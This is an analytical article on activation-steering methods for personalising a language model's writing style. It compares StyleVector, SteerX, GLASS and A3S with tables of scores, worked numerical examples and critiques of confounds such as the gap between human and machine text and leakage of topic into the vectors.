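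The mean difference and the first principal component can give very different directions. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and an author's history of two texts gives the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). The mean difference is (1, 0), because the second number cancels out. The first principal component is (0, 1), because the squares add up to 18 along the second number and only 2 along the first. If the second number measures how much a text is about sport, the principal component is a topic direction. Its sign is also arbitrary, since v and −v fit equally well, so the experimenter needs another step to determine which one points toward the author.

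Logistic regression accounts for how much the texts vary. If real and neutral texts differ by the same average amount in two of an activation's numbers, but the second varies more from text to text, logistic regression will rely more on the first, while the mean difference weights them equally. But an activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and the average history in these experiments has between 18 and 287 texts. With so few texts, many directions separate the two sets perfectly, and which one logistic regression finds depends on details of the fitting.

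All three options improved on the unsteered model. Zhang and colleagues used the mean difference for their main experiments because it did very well despite being the simplest. They also found that steering more tokens gave a larger improvement.

### Uneven gains across tasks

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-chat on two collections of personalised writing tasks, LaMP (short texts) and LongLaMP (long texts). Each output was scored against the text the person actually wrote. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for StyleVector and two alternatives. One alternative puts two of the person's past texts in the prompt, and the other trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on the person's history.

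| Task | Texts per person | No personalisation | Past texts in prompt | Adapter | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 120 | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 0.1299 | 0.1256 | 0.1303 | 0.1361 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1364 | 0.1448 |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 |
| Paper titles | 90 | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 |
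| Tweets | 18 | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2341 | 0.2827 |

StyleVector has the highest score in every row, but its gain over the unsteered model ranges from 0.2% on abstracts to 26% on paper titles. A longer history did not mean a larger gain, since tweets have the fewest texts per person and the second-largest improvement. The ROUGE-L of 0.04 on headlines means that two ten-word headlines share less than half a word on average, so the base model must have performed poorly on the task itself.

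The pattern also changes with the base model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, ran StyleVector on Llama 3 8B with other users and only five texts per person. It raised the score by only 1.5% for paper titles (0.3880 to 0.3937) but by 16% for headlines (0.1311 to 0.1524). A gain of 26% on titles therefore reflects Llama-2-7B-chat as much as the style of the people who wrote them. All of these scores may also reflect shared content, as ROUGE scores generally do.

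The storage savings are much clearer. One vector takes about 0.01 MB, while an adapter takes 17 MB, so a service with a million users would need about 10 GB instead of 17 TB. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per person, about a fifth as long as training an adapter.

### A personal style, or human writing in general?

StyleVector's positive examples are all human text and its negative examples are all machine text. Apart from differences in the prompts people answered, we can split the vector exactly into two parts:

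person − machine = (people in general − machine) + (person − people in general)

Each term is an average activation. All authors share the first bracket, so only the second distinguishes them. If the shared part has length 3 and each author's own part has length 1 at right angles to it, the vectors of two authors with unrelated styles will have a cosine of 0.9. Steering with any author's vector would then make the output less like GPT-3.5, and that alone could increase its overlap with a human-written text.

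The same problem affects the evidence that the base model represents personal style. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each user to tell that user's texts from the neutral answers. The AUC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. They take this as a sign that user-specific style is present throughout the network, but a probe that had only learned to detect machine-written text could do just as well. Changing the model that wrote the neutral answers made little difference to the steering results, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because the new answers were also machine-written.

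Part of the vector seems to be specific to the user. The users' vectors form clusters, and users in the same cluster share habits, such as opening a headline with a number and closing it with "(PHOTOS)" (though this may be a news site's house style). For one user who writes about parenting, the tokens in past headlines that were closest to the vector included the colon and "ips", from "tips". The steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite this user's past headlines without colons and computed a new vector from them. With that vector, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". A general difference between human and machine writing can't easily explain such a specific change, but this is a single example.

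Three simple controls would measure how much of the effect is personal. The first is to steer with another user's vector. If the score stays the same, the gain had nothing to do with the individual. The second is to subtract the average of all users' vectors from each one before steering. The third, and cleanest, is to replace the neutral answers with texts that other people wrote in response to the same prompts, which removes the difference between human and machine writing from the vector. Zhang and colleagues used none of these controls. The texts needed for the third are hard to find, because two people rarely write the same email or review the same product.

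### Two translators of the same novel

Literary translation is an exception, since popular novels often have several translations. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses novels in seven languages, each with two English versions by professional translators. The content of each paragraph is fixed, so the translators differ only in how they express it. In *Pinocchio*, one translator writes "The sea plays funny tricks" and the other writes "The sea makes extraordinary changes".

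The researchers scored the outputs with classifiers trained to decide whether a paragraph was by the first translator, the second translator or a language model. The classifiers averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

For steering, they compared the usual difference in means with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and converts the list back into an approximation of the activation. Each number in the list is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise. The steering method works as follows:

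1. Take 20 paragraphs and record activations for each source paragraph followed by the translator's version, and again followed by the model's own version.
2. Convert all the activations into features.
3. Compute the mutual information between each feature and the label "translator" or "machine". This measures how much the feature's value reveals about the label. Keep the 40 most informative features.
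4. During generation, raise the features typical of the translator to at least their average level in the examples, and lower those typical of the machine to at most theirs.
5. Convert the features back into an activation and multiply it by α.

The contrast is still between human and machine, but the classifier can show which human translator the output resembles. Scalena and colleagues report the probability for the intended translator and the total for both translators. Each cell shows the intended translator's probability first, then the other translator's, calculated by subtraction.

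| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
| 20 examples in prompt | 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.26 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.19 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.27 / 0.12 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.28 |

On the Gemma models, steering raised the number for the intended translator by 0.12 to 0.25, and the number for the other translator by at most 0.06. If steering only made the text more human, both numbers would have risen together. Even vectors built against machine text can therefore carry a good deal of one person's style. The Llama figures are harder to interpret because the two numbers differ even without steering. They should be equal, since each translator is the target half of the time.

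Scalena and colleagues also ran the cleanest of the controls above, using the other human translator's version as the contrast instead of the model's. The results were generally comparable, and neither contrast was clearly better. Since a vector without any human-machine difference worked about as well, this is further evidence that the personal part has its own effect. The result does not show how large that part is in StyleVector, where the texts are shorter and the writers are not professional stylists.

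The classifier's results are not fully reliable. At strengths of up to 150, it gave the output in some languages a near-100% probability of being human, although the output was mostly nonsense. It had apparently learned to label anything that doesn't look like the model's usual translation as human. The translators in each language are also represented by a single book, so the classifier may rely on details such as how each translator spells the characters' names. Even at the recommended strength of 5, where translation quality did not suffer, it gave the smallest model's steered output a 61% probability of being machine translation.

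### Keeping topic out of the vector

Topic can leak into a vector as well as a score. In StyleVector, the neutral answer responds to the same prompt as the real text, so the topic cancels only as far as the prompt determines it. For Reddit posts, the average prompt is about a tenth as long as the post, so most of the details are the writer's own. Asked for a post about the first warm weekend of the year, GPT-3.5 may write about picnics while a gardener writes about seedlings. If the gardener mentions seedlings often enough, that topic will end up in the vector. A paraphrase of the gardener's own post would be a closer match than GPT-3.5's answer, just as a second translation is.

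Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to find the parts of a text that reflect the person. They score each token in a past text by how much more predictable it becomes when a language model has seen the person's other texts:

Δ = log p(token | other texts, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

Suppose a reviewer calls a film a "gem". If the reviewer's other reviews raise the probability of "gem" from 2% to 8%, Δ is log 4 = 1.39, which is above the threshold of 1 that SteerX uses for reviews, so SteerX keeps the word. If they raise the probability of "movie" from 30% to 33%, Δ is only 0.10, and SteerX drops the word. A language model then turns the remaining tokens into a short description of the reviewer's preferences. SteerX steers with a blend of the usual StyleVector difference and a second difference that uses this description in place of the real text.

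This removes common words, but it doesn't separate style from topic. The gardener's other posts make "compost" more predictable too, so it would pass the test as easily as "gem". Zhao and colleagues want to capture preferences in general, which can include content, so this may not be a fault for their purpose. Removing common words can also discard evidence of style. Mosteller and Wallace used such words to tell Madison from Hamilton, but a slightly higher rate of "upon" would rarely reach the threshold. The descriptions are also about a person's style without being written in it. One description of a user's reviews is that they "often include quantifiable observations", a phrase the user is unlikely to write.

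The gains over StyleVector were small and not consistent. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap that Zhao and colleagues treat as their main one, the scores were:

| Base model | Task | StyleVector | With SteerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reviews | 0.2099 | 0.2140 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reddit posts | 0.1896 | 0.1940 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reviews | 0.2199 | 0.2191 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reddit posts | 0.2148 | 0.2154 |

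Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, leave the texts as they are and clean the vector instead. Their method needs texts from several classes, such as different concepts, and for a target class t it works like this:

1. Average the activations in each class, then average the class means to get a grand mean. The starting vector δ is the target's mean minus the grand mean.
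2. Subtract the grand mean from every activation. For each class c, compute a matrix S_c that gives the mean square of the class's activations along any direction.
3. Compute A = S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other classes), where r sets how heavily to penalise what the other classes share.
4. Find the k perpendicular directions with the largest values in A (its leading eigenvectors). Keep the part of δ that lies along them and discard the rest.

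In a simple example, one direction represents short sentences and another represents gardening, and we ignore how they vary together. If the target's mean squares are 4 and 9 and the averages for the other classes are 1 and 10, then with r = 1 the values in A are 4 − 1 = 3 and 9 − 10 = −1. Keeping only the short-sentence direction, which has the larger value, changes a starting vector of (1.5, 2) to (1.5, 0) and so removes its gardening component.

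Xenos and colleagues tested this by skewing the data toward one topic. They took ten concepts from *AxBench*, sorted the example texts into five topic groups, and built two datasets of the same size, one with a natural mix of topics and another with about 90% of its examples from one group. Without the projection in step 4, the skewed data cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine with the dominant topic's direction was 0.849, so the topic accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543, which is 88% of the method's score on balanced data. Removing the topic's direction by hand, which requires knowing the topic, gave a score of 0.583.

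This is the best evidence so far that a topic can be removed from a steering vector without labels, but Xenos and colleagues tested concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness, not authors. With authors, the result depends heavily on which other authors are used for comparison. In the example above, the method discarded gardening because the other classes varied along it at least as much as the target did. If the other authors never mention gardening and their average is 0.5, the value for gardening in A becomes 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 3 for short sentences. The method would then keep gardening and discard the short sentences. To capture a gardener's style, an experimenter would have to compare that author with other gardeners. Only a few may be needed, since five to ten comparison classes gave most of the benefit in the *AxBench* experiments. It is harder to get enough text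 from the target author, and the matrices in step 2 become unreliable with few examples.

### Several vectors for one person

Representing a person by a single vector also treats their writing style as the same on every occasion. GLASS, a method Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, gives each person one global vector for constant habits and a local vector for each kind of prompt they tend to answer.

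To compute the local vectors, GLASS groups the person's past prompts by the words in them. Within each group, it takes some of the person's texts, puts a few more examples of their writing before each one, and records the base model's activations for the text. It then subtracts the activations for answers that the model writes after seeing examples by other people, and averages the differences to get the group's local vector. At generation time, GLASS picks the group closest to the new prompt and adds the global vector at one layer and that group's local vector at another.

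The positives are still human text and the negatives machine text, so the confound remains, though the examples by other people may make the model's answers more human-like. Because the texts are grouped by their words, the groups are largely topics. A prompt about gardening gets a vector made from the person's gardening texts, and any topic that leaks into the vector will usually match the prompt. This helps a drafting assistant and improves the ROUGE score, but it makes the effect on style harder to isolate.

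The global vector comes from a sparse autoencoder. GLASS converts the activation of every token the person wrote into features, averages the features, and converts the average back into an activation. Chen and colleagues expect this to separate style from content. However, the conversion back is linear, so converting the average gives the same result as averaging the converted activations:

W × average(z) + b = average(Wz + b)

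where z is a token's list of features, and W and b are the autoencoder's parameters. The global vector is therefore just the average activation of the person's texts, minus whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. No step selects features of style, as the translation method does with mutual information, so a feature for gardening that is active throughout the person's texts will still be in the vector. The autoencoder did help in practice. On paper titles, it raised ROUGE-L from 0.3829 for a plain average of activations to 0.4064. Chen and colleagues also report that vectors from the autoencoder lost less performance than others when they mismatched the topics of the positive and negative texts.

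Most of the gain comes from the global vector. These are ROUGE-L scores on Llama 3 8B:

| | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1311 | 0.3880 |
| StyleVector | 0.1524 | 0.3937 |
| GLASS, local vectors only | 0.1379 | 0.3895 |
| GLASS, global vector only | 0.1552 | 0.4099 |
| GLASS, both | 0.1640 | 0.4300 |

The local vectors do little alone but help somewhat when combined with the global one. GLASS has some advantage on this measure because it uses ROUGE-L to choose the examples for its local vectors. GPT-5 also rated how well each output matched the user, from 1 (generic) to 5 (a strong match). Unsteered text averaged about 1.1 on all four tasks, StyleVector between 1.85 and 2.02, and GLASS between 1.99 and 2.16. Both methods made the text less generic, but their averages stayed well below the scale's midpoint of 3.

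Even when an author has a separate vector for each situation, each vector still mixes the habits that make up their style. If someone writes short sentences with many exclamation marks, each of their vectors will contain both habits. Zhang and colleagues concede that a single vector per user may mix several dimensions of style, such as word choice, sentence structure and patterns of discourse. They suggest representing each user by a sparse combination of vectors for separate concepts, which would allow control over each component of the style.

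## Splitting an author's style into aspects and merging them

Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), which Tran and colleagues published in September 2026, computes a steering vector for each of several aspects of an author's style and merges the vectors into one. To get contrasting texts for a new author, it uses the author's exemplar as the positive text for every aspect and has the base model write the negative texts.

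### Reversing one aspect at a time

Tran and colleagues took seven aspects from books on rhetoric, literary terms and composition: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface form (capital letters, punctuation, emojis and so on). For each aspect, a prompt tells the base model to rewrite the exemplar with that aspect reversed and the meaning unchanged. Suppose the exemplar is "My bike is a stubborn old mule. It hates hills. So do I." The rewrites might be:

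| Reversed aspect | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Tone | "My bike is a stubborn old mule. It struggles on hills and, sadly, so do I." |
| Perspective | "Her bike is a stubborn old mule. It hates hills. So does she." |
| Syntax | "My bike, which is a stubborn old mule, hates hills as much as I do." |
| Figurative language | "My bike is old and hard to ride. It is slow on hills. So am I." |

The model writes four variants for each aspect. If h(t) is the activation for the exemplar at a given layer, averaged over all its tokens, and h(y) is the same for a variant, the vector for aspect d is

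s_d = h(t) − the average of h(y) over the four variants for d

A3S merges these vectors at each layer and adds the result to the model's activations as it rewrites a source text. A search sets the steering strength for each text. In the main tests, Tran and colleagues merged four of the seven aspects (figurative language, tone, perspective and structure), so each author needed 16 variants, which took about half a minute. A3S averages over all tokens, so its vectors depend less on how a text ends than StyleVector's, which use only the last token.

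Averaging four variants should cancel out anything peculiar to one of them, but only if the variants differ. Tran and colleagues report that they used greedy decoding for all generation, including the variants. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time, and averaging four identical variants is no better than using one. They do not explain how the four variants came to differ, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess. Random sampling would make them differ, and so would giving the model a different part of the exemplar each time.

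The word "opposite" is also ambiguous. The vocabulary prompt lists several possible switches, such as between American and British English, formal and informal, or poetic and plain. The model might rewrite one informal writer's text in formal English and another's in American English, so their vocabulary vectors would represent different contrasts.

### How well the rewrites isolate an aspect

GPT-4.1 rated how much each of six aspects had changed in each rewrite, from 0 to 5 (surface form was not included). This tested whether the rewrites changed only the intended aspect, using 200 rewrites per aspect. Purity@1 is the share of rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most, and Purity@2 is the share in which it ranked in the top two. Random scores would give a Purity@1 of about 0.17 and a Purity@2 of about 0.33.

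| Aspect | Purity@1 | Purity@2 | StyleCAV when steering with this aspect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.965 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.940 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.680 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.590 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.510 | 0.399 |

Purity for structure is not far above chance. Tran and colleagues explain that a model can swap a word without changing anything else, but reorganising a text tends to change its tone, syntax and wording too. Their prompt for structure makes this worse by allowing changes to sentence length, which is also part of syntax. Even high purity doesn't show that only one aspect changed, because a rewrite that scores 5 for vocabulary and 4 for tone counts as a success for vocabulary.

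The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B with one aspect's vector while it rewrote Reddit comments. It shows how similar the output was to the exemplar, measured with StyleCAV. Without steering, the score was −0.196. The Towards formula can't give a negative number, so these scores must be plain cosines.

Except for tone, the purest aspects produced the lowest style scores. This may be because an impure rewrite reverses several of the author's habits at once, so its vector contains more of the author's style. That would help imitation, but it would also mean that the vector for figurative language works partly because it contains other habits too.

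### What the aspect vectors share

Tran and colleagues measured the cosine between each pair of aspect vectors and averaged it over 15 authors. The average was strongly positive for every pair. They then used the vectors' first principal component as an estimate of what the vectors share, and removed it. Among the residual vectors, 60% of pairs had negative cosines, and the residuals for perspective and structure pointed away from those for syntax and vocabulary.

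The researchers conclude that the aspects share an "authorship" direction and conflict in everything else, which would explain why simple averaging fails. But removing a shared component creates some of this conflict by itself. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but removing their shared component, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites.

With six vectors the effect is weaker but still substantial. Suppose the six residuals all have length 1 and sum to zero. The squared length of their sum is the six squared lengths plus twice the cosines of the 15 pairs, so

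0 = 6 + 2 × 15 × average cosine

and the average cosine is −0.2. Real residuals have different lengths, and whether they sum to exactly zero depends on how the principal component was computed. If the calculation subtracts the average vector first, the residuals sum to zero. If it doesn't, they sum to zero once each is multiplied by its aspect vector's length along the shared component. Since all the aspect vectors align with the shared component, these multipliers should be positive, and at least some pairs must still disagree.

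If six residuals of equal length pointed in random directions, except that they had to sum to zero, nearly every pair would have a cosine close to −0.2 in a space with thousands of dimensions, and close to 100% of pairs would be negative. A figure of 60% is therefore not a sign of unusual conflict. The other 40% of pairs were not negative, which is surprising and suggests that the residuals form groups. For example, if the aspects formed two groups of three that agreed within each group and opposed each other across groups, 9 of the 15 pairs would be negative, which is exactly 60%.

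Brain imaging researchers long argued about the same problem. Many remove the whole brain's average signal from the signal at each point, after which some regions appear to work in opposition. In 2009, two papers gave opposite advice on whether to do this. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (Murphy and Fox, 2017), a joint review by an author from each side, agrees that the procedure mathematically forces some correlations to be negative but doesn't determine which ones. Likewise, the informative part of the A3S result is which aspects oppose each other. If perspective and structure consistently oppose syntax and vocabulary across authors, the calculation alone doesn't explain that pattern.

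The residuals are also large, averaging 0.627 of the length of their aspect vectors, which corresponds to 0.39 of the squared length. The ratio of lengths was 0.36 for tone and 0.37 for vocabulary, but at least 0.82 for figurative language, perspective and structure. Some of these figures need checking. Removing a vector's part along one direction can't make it longer, so each ratio must lie between 0 and 1. With an average of 0.82 or more, the standard deviation can then be at most about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.487 for perspective and 0.474 for structure. One possible explanation is that the calculation also subtracted the average vector, which can make a residual longer than the original vector.

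### Mean, median, TIES and PCB

The simplest ways to merge aspect vectors are to take their mean or median at each position. Tran and colleagues compare these with two existing methods for merging fine-tuned models. Those methods work on task vectors, each of which is a model's parameters after fine-tuning on a task minus its parameters before. A3S applies the same arithmetic to activations.

The older of the two methods is TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed to prevent two kinds of loss. When one model has changed a parameter for good reason and the others have barely changed it, an average dilutes the important change. When two models have changed it in opposite directions, an average cancels both. TIES deals with them in three steps:

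1. Trim. In each vector, keep the largest values and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the largest 20% worked about as well as keeping everything.
2. Elect a sign. At each position, add up the remaining values from all the vectors and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with that sign, ignoring the zeros.

Suppose four aspect vectors have the values 3, 2, −1 and 0.1 at some position, and trimming sets the 0.1 to zero. The total is 4, so the elected sign is positive, and TIES averages 3 and 2 to get 2.5. The mean of the original four values is about 1.03 and the median is 1.05. TIES therefore stays closer to the two large positive values, but it discards the −1, which might come from the only aspect that captures how the author orders an argument.

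*Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced parameter competition balancing (PCB), which weights each value instead of picking a winner. The original version scores each value on how large it is within its own vector and how well it agrees with the values at the same position in the other vectors. It multiplies the two scores, drops the values with the lowest products and takes a weighted average of the rest.

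The formula that Tran and colleagues give for A3S is different:

merged vector = the sum over all aspects k of (R_k + A_k) × s_k

At each position, R_k is the absolute value of aspect k's entry divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the aspects' entries. A_k is a single number for the whole vector, its cosine similarity with the combination of the other aspects' vectors. The formula adds R_k and A_k, and doesn't divide by the total weight. In practice, A3S also keeps only half of the positions, based on their scores, and rescales the scores. The following example leaves out both steps.

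Take two aspect vectors, (2, 2) and (2, −1), which agree on the first number and conflict on the second. Their cosine is 2/(√8 × √5) = 0.316, so A is 0.316 for both. At the first position the values are equal, so each R is 0.5. At the second, R is 2/3 for the first vector and 1/3 for the second. The merged vector is

- first number: (0.5 + 0.316) × 2 + (0.5 + 0.316) × 2 = 3.26
- second number: (0.667 + 0.316) × 2 − (0.333 + 0.316) × 1 = 1.32

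| Method | Merged vector | Second number as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | (2, 0.5) | 25% |
| PCB | (3.26, 1.32) | 40% |
| TIES, without trimming | (2, 2) | 100% |

PCB gives the disputed position more weight than the mean does and less than TIES does. The extra weight comes from R, which favours the larger value wherever two aspects disagree. The R terms alone would give (2, 1). The A terms add 0.316 × (4, 1), which has the same direction as the mean. In A3S, A also raises the weight of any aspect that resembles the others, which strengthens what the aspects share more than what is specific to each.

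The PCB vector in this example is 1.7 times as long as the mean. Dividing by the total weight at each position, which is 1 + 0.316 + 0.316 = 1.63, would give (2, 0.81). This vector is almost as short as the mean and has the same direction as before, so the missing division affects only the length. Length matters when researchers compare merging methods at the same steering strength, because a longer vector changes the activations more.

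### Testing the residuals

If the residuals were noise, removing them would do no harm. Tran and colleagues tested this by steering with the shared component, scaled to length 1, plus λ times the merged residuals. With λ = 0 the residuals are absent, and with λ = −1 they are reversed. The StyleCAV scores on Reddit comments at a steering strength of 0.5 were:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
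|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCAV | 0.153 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.359 |

The comparison between −1 and 1 is the best evidence that the residuals carry something StyleCAV identifies as the author's style. Reversing the residuals doesn't change their length, so the increase from 0.153 to 0.339 must come mainly from their direction.

The increase from 0.267 to 0.339 is harder to interpret because adding residuals also makes the vector longer. With the shared component alone, increasing the steering strength from 0.4 to 0.5 raised the score from 0.088 to 0.267, so slightly stronger steering with it might have raised the score as much as adding the residuals did. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) avoids this problem in a similar test. It removes from each of three empathy vectors the part that the other two can account for, then rescales the remainder to a matched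 length before steering.

Residuals alone scored −0.166 at a strength of 0.5 and −0.218 at 0.4. Unsteered text scored −0.196, so the residuals had roughly no effect, rather than pushing the text away from the author's style. Tran and colleagues take the negative scores as proof that residuals can't work without the shared component, and they may be right.

The shared component accounts for 87% of the improvement. Steering with it alone raised the score by 0.463 over unsteered text, and adding the residuals raised it by another 0.072.

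*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows in a similar experiment on emotions that keeping part of the shared component can work better than keeping all or none of it. Kuli steered Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, toward four emotions. Removing the vectors' shared component changed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from +0.69 to −0.56. The table shows the probability that an emotion classifier gave to the intended emotion, with every vector scaled to the same length before steering.

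| Intended emotion | Whole vector | Half of the shared component | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprised | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The whole "angry" vector made Moshi sound happy more often than angry. Halving the shared component corrected this, but removing all of it made anger almost disappear. "Sad", which has little in common with the other three emotions, did slightly better without the shared component. Tran and colleagues tried different amounts of the residuals, which also changes the balance between the residuals and the shared component. Their score was still rising at the largest amount they report, so A3S might benefit from even less of the shared component.

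### How many aspects are needed?

A3S rests on the idea that several aspects capture an author better than one. To test it, Tran and colleagues merged different numbers of aspects by each method. These are StyleCAV scores on the Reddit development data:

| Aspects merged | PCB | Mean | Median | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language and tone | 0.483 | 0.446 | 0.456 | not reported |
| The same, plus perspective | 0.461 | 0.462 | 0.428 | 0.438 |
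| The same, plus perspective and structure | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.459 | 0.428 |
| All aspects | 0.388 | 0.396 | 0.422 | 0.390 |

PCB with four aspects scores highest, but figurative language alone scores 0.463, better than four aspects merged by mean, median or TIES. With PCB, adding a second aspect raises the score by 0.020, and adding two more raises it by 0.002. The 0.002 gain is too small to be meaningful, because the paper reports both 0.480 and 0.485 for what appears to be the same four-aspect setting.

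Using all aspects lowers the score for every method, perhaps partly because the weaker aspects dilute the better ones. Surface form scored only 0.103 by itself, which is odd because StyleCAV is very sensitive to punctuation and capitals. The cause may be the prompt, which has the model add emojis, capitals or bullet points when the exemplar is ordinary prose. The resulting vector points away from emojis, which the source text probably didn't have.

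PCB did worst of the four methods at merging all the aspects, where it should have been most useful if its advantage came from resolving conflicts between them. Its lead with four aspects also appears only on StyleCAV. On LUAR, averaging figurative language and tone scored higher (0.312 against 0.304), and on StyleDistance, figurative language alone scored higher (0.761 against 0.753). Tran and colleagues chose the four aspects on this same development data, so PCB's lead may partly be luck.

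The choice of contrast produces by far the largest gain. The score was 0.055 when the researchers contrasted the exemplar with a neutral paraphrase, as StyleVector does, and 0.463 when they contrasted it with a rewrite that reversed its figurative language. A reversed rewrite may provide a clearer signal. Suppose the exemplar is at 2 on some scale of style, a neutral paraphrase is at 0 and a reversed rewrite is at −3, and each rewrite also differs from the exemplar by 2 in some irrelevant way. The neutral contrast then gives the vector (2, 2), whose cosine with the style direction is 0.71, while the reversed contrast gives (5, 2), whose cosine is 0.93.

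The size of this gap depends heavily on the base model. On the Reddit test with Qwen, the neutral contrast had a StyleCAV Towards score of 0.655, close to the 0.678 for full A3S.

The evidence for reversing the author's style is therefore stronger than the evidence for dividing it into many aspects. A useful control would ask the model for the opposite of the exemplar in every respect, without naming any aspect, and use as many rewrites as A3S does. If the resulting vector matched A3S, the aspects would be unnecessary. Tran and colleagues ran these ablations only on Reddit data, which is poorly suited to testing the benefit of structure because a two-sentence comment has very little of it. The best number of aspects could be higher for essays or stories.

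### Is the shared component the author?

All of an author's aspect vectors start from the same exemplar. Let m_d be the average activation of the rewrites for aspect d, and c the average over all the aspects. Each vector is then

s_d = (h(t) − c) − (m_d − c)

The first bracket, the difference between the exemplar and the average rewrite, is the same for every aspect, which is why the vectors align. It contains some of the author's style, because each rewrite removes part of that style. But a person wrote the exemplar and the base model wrote the rewrites, so the bracket also contains the difference between human and machine text that affects StyleVector. It may contain topic too, if the rewrites drop details about the subject.

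One of A3S's rewrites of a Reddit comment shows how this can affect the output. The source says that the footballer Marco Verratti is "practically untouchable" and that his club won't sell him. The exemplar has several outbursts in capitals, such as "WHERE CAN I GET ONE". The steered model wrote most of its version in capitals, with five exclamation marks and "UNTACHOOL" for "untouchable". Surface form isn't one of the four merged aspects. The model probably tidied up the capitals whichever aspect it was reversing, so every vector would include the difference between messy and tidy text. Messy typing is part of this author's style, but it's also common among Reddit users.

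Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites, and suggest repeating the analysis with other models. This would help, but models share many habits, so a component that appeared with every model could still be a general difference between human and machine text. Comparing the shared components of the 15 authors would be more informative. If they have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, most of what they contain is not specific to any one author. Another option is to remove the human text from the comparison by using the model's closest paraphrase of the exemplar as the positive text.

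Some existing evidence suggests that the vectors capture something about the author, beyond the difference between human and machine text. Tran and colleagues used each aspect's vector to tell the target author's text from another author's, which worked best in the middle layers for most aspects. A direction that only separated human from machine text would not help distinguish two people. But topic could still have helped, since the two people probably write about different things.

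Kuli's study of emotion used a further control that would suit A3S. The vectors for different emotions came from the same ten speakers, so the shared voices could make them look alike. Kuli rebuilt the vectors from separate halves of the speakers and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to shared speakers. For A3S, one could compute the tone vector from half of the author's posts and the syntax vector from the other half. Any remaining alignment could not be due to the content of particular posts.

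Work on model personas gives another reason for caution. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three large models answer 240 questions as 275 characters, such as an editor or a jester. They averaged the activations for each role and computed the principal components of these averages. In all three models, the first component ran from roles like "consultant" and "reviewer" to roles like "bard" and "ghost". The models' default assistant character was almost at one end of this range but nearer the middle on other components. The characters differed most in how far they were from the model's normal way of answering.

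The first principal component of an author's aspect vectors might similarly measure distance from the base model's usual writing. The analogy is loose, because Lu and colleagues compared many characters, while A3S compares several rewrites of one person's text. But if it holds, steering along this shared component would mainly move the model away from its usual writing. Most of the 87% of the improvement that came from the component might then not be specific to the author.

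Whether a dominant component is worth keeping can't be judged from geometry alone. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) treats the leading components of its emotion vectors as differences between tasks and removes them. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), however, removing a dominant difference direction lowered the success of the stronger answer-based vectors by 8 to 22 percentage points. What the component represents depends on what the texts used to build the vectors have in common, which in A3S includes both the author and the rewriting model.

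### Discovering aspects instead of naming them

The low purity of structure may be a sign that the base model doesn't divide style into the aspects that rhetoricians use. Tran and colleagues leave open whether researchers could discover the aspects from the model's activations.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, describe a method that could be adapted for this purpose:

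1. Record the activation of every token in a set of positive texts and a set of negative ones.
2. Pair each positive activation with the negative one most similar to it, and subtract. The two tokens are often alike, so the difference should mostly reflect their contexts.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns a limited number of component directions and represents each difference as a sum of a few of them, with no negative weights.
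4. Steer a model with each component, and have a language model compare the results with unsteered text and describe what changed.
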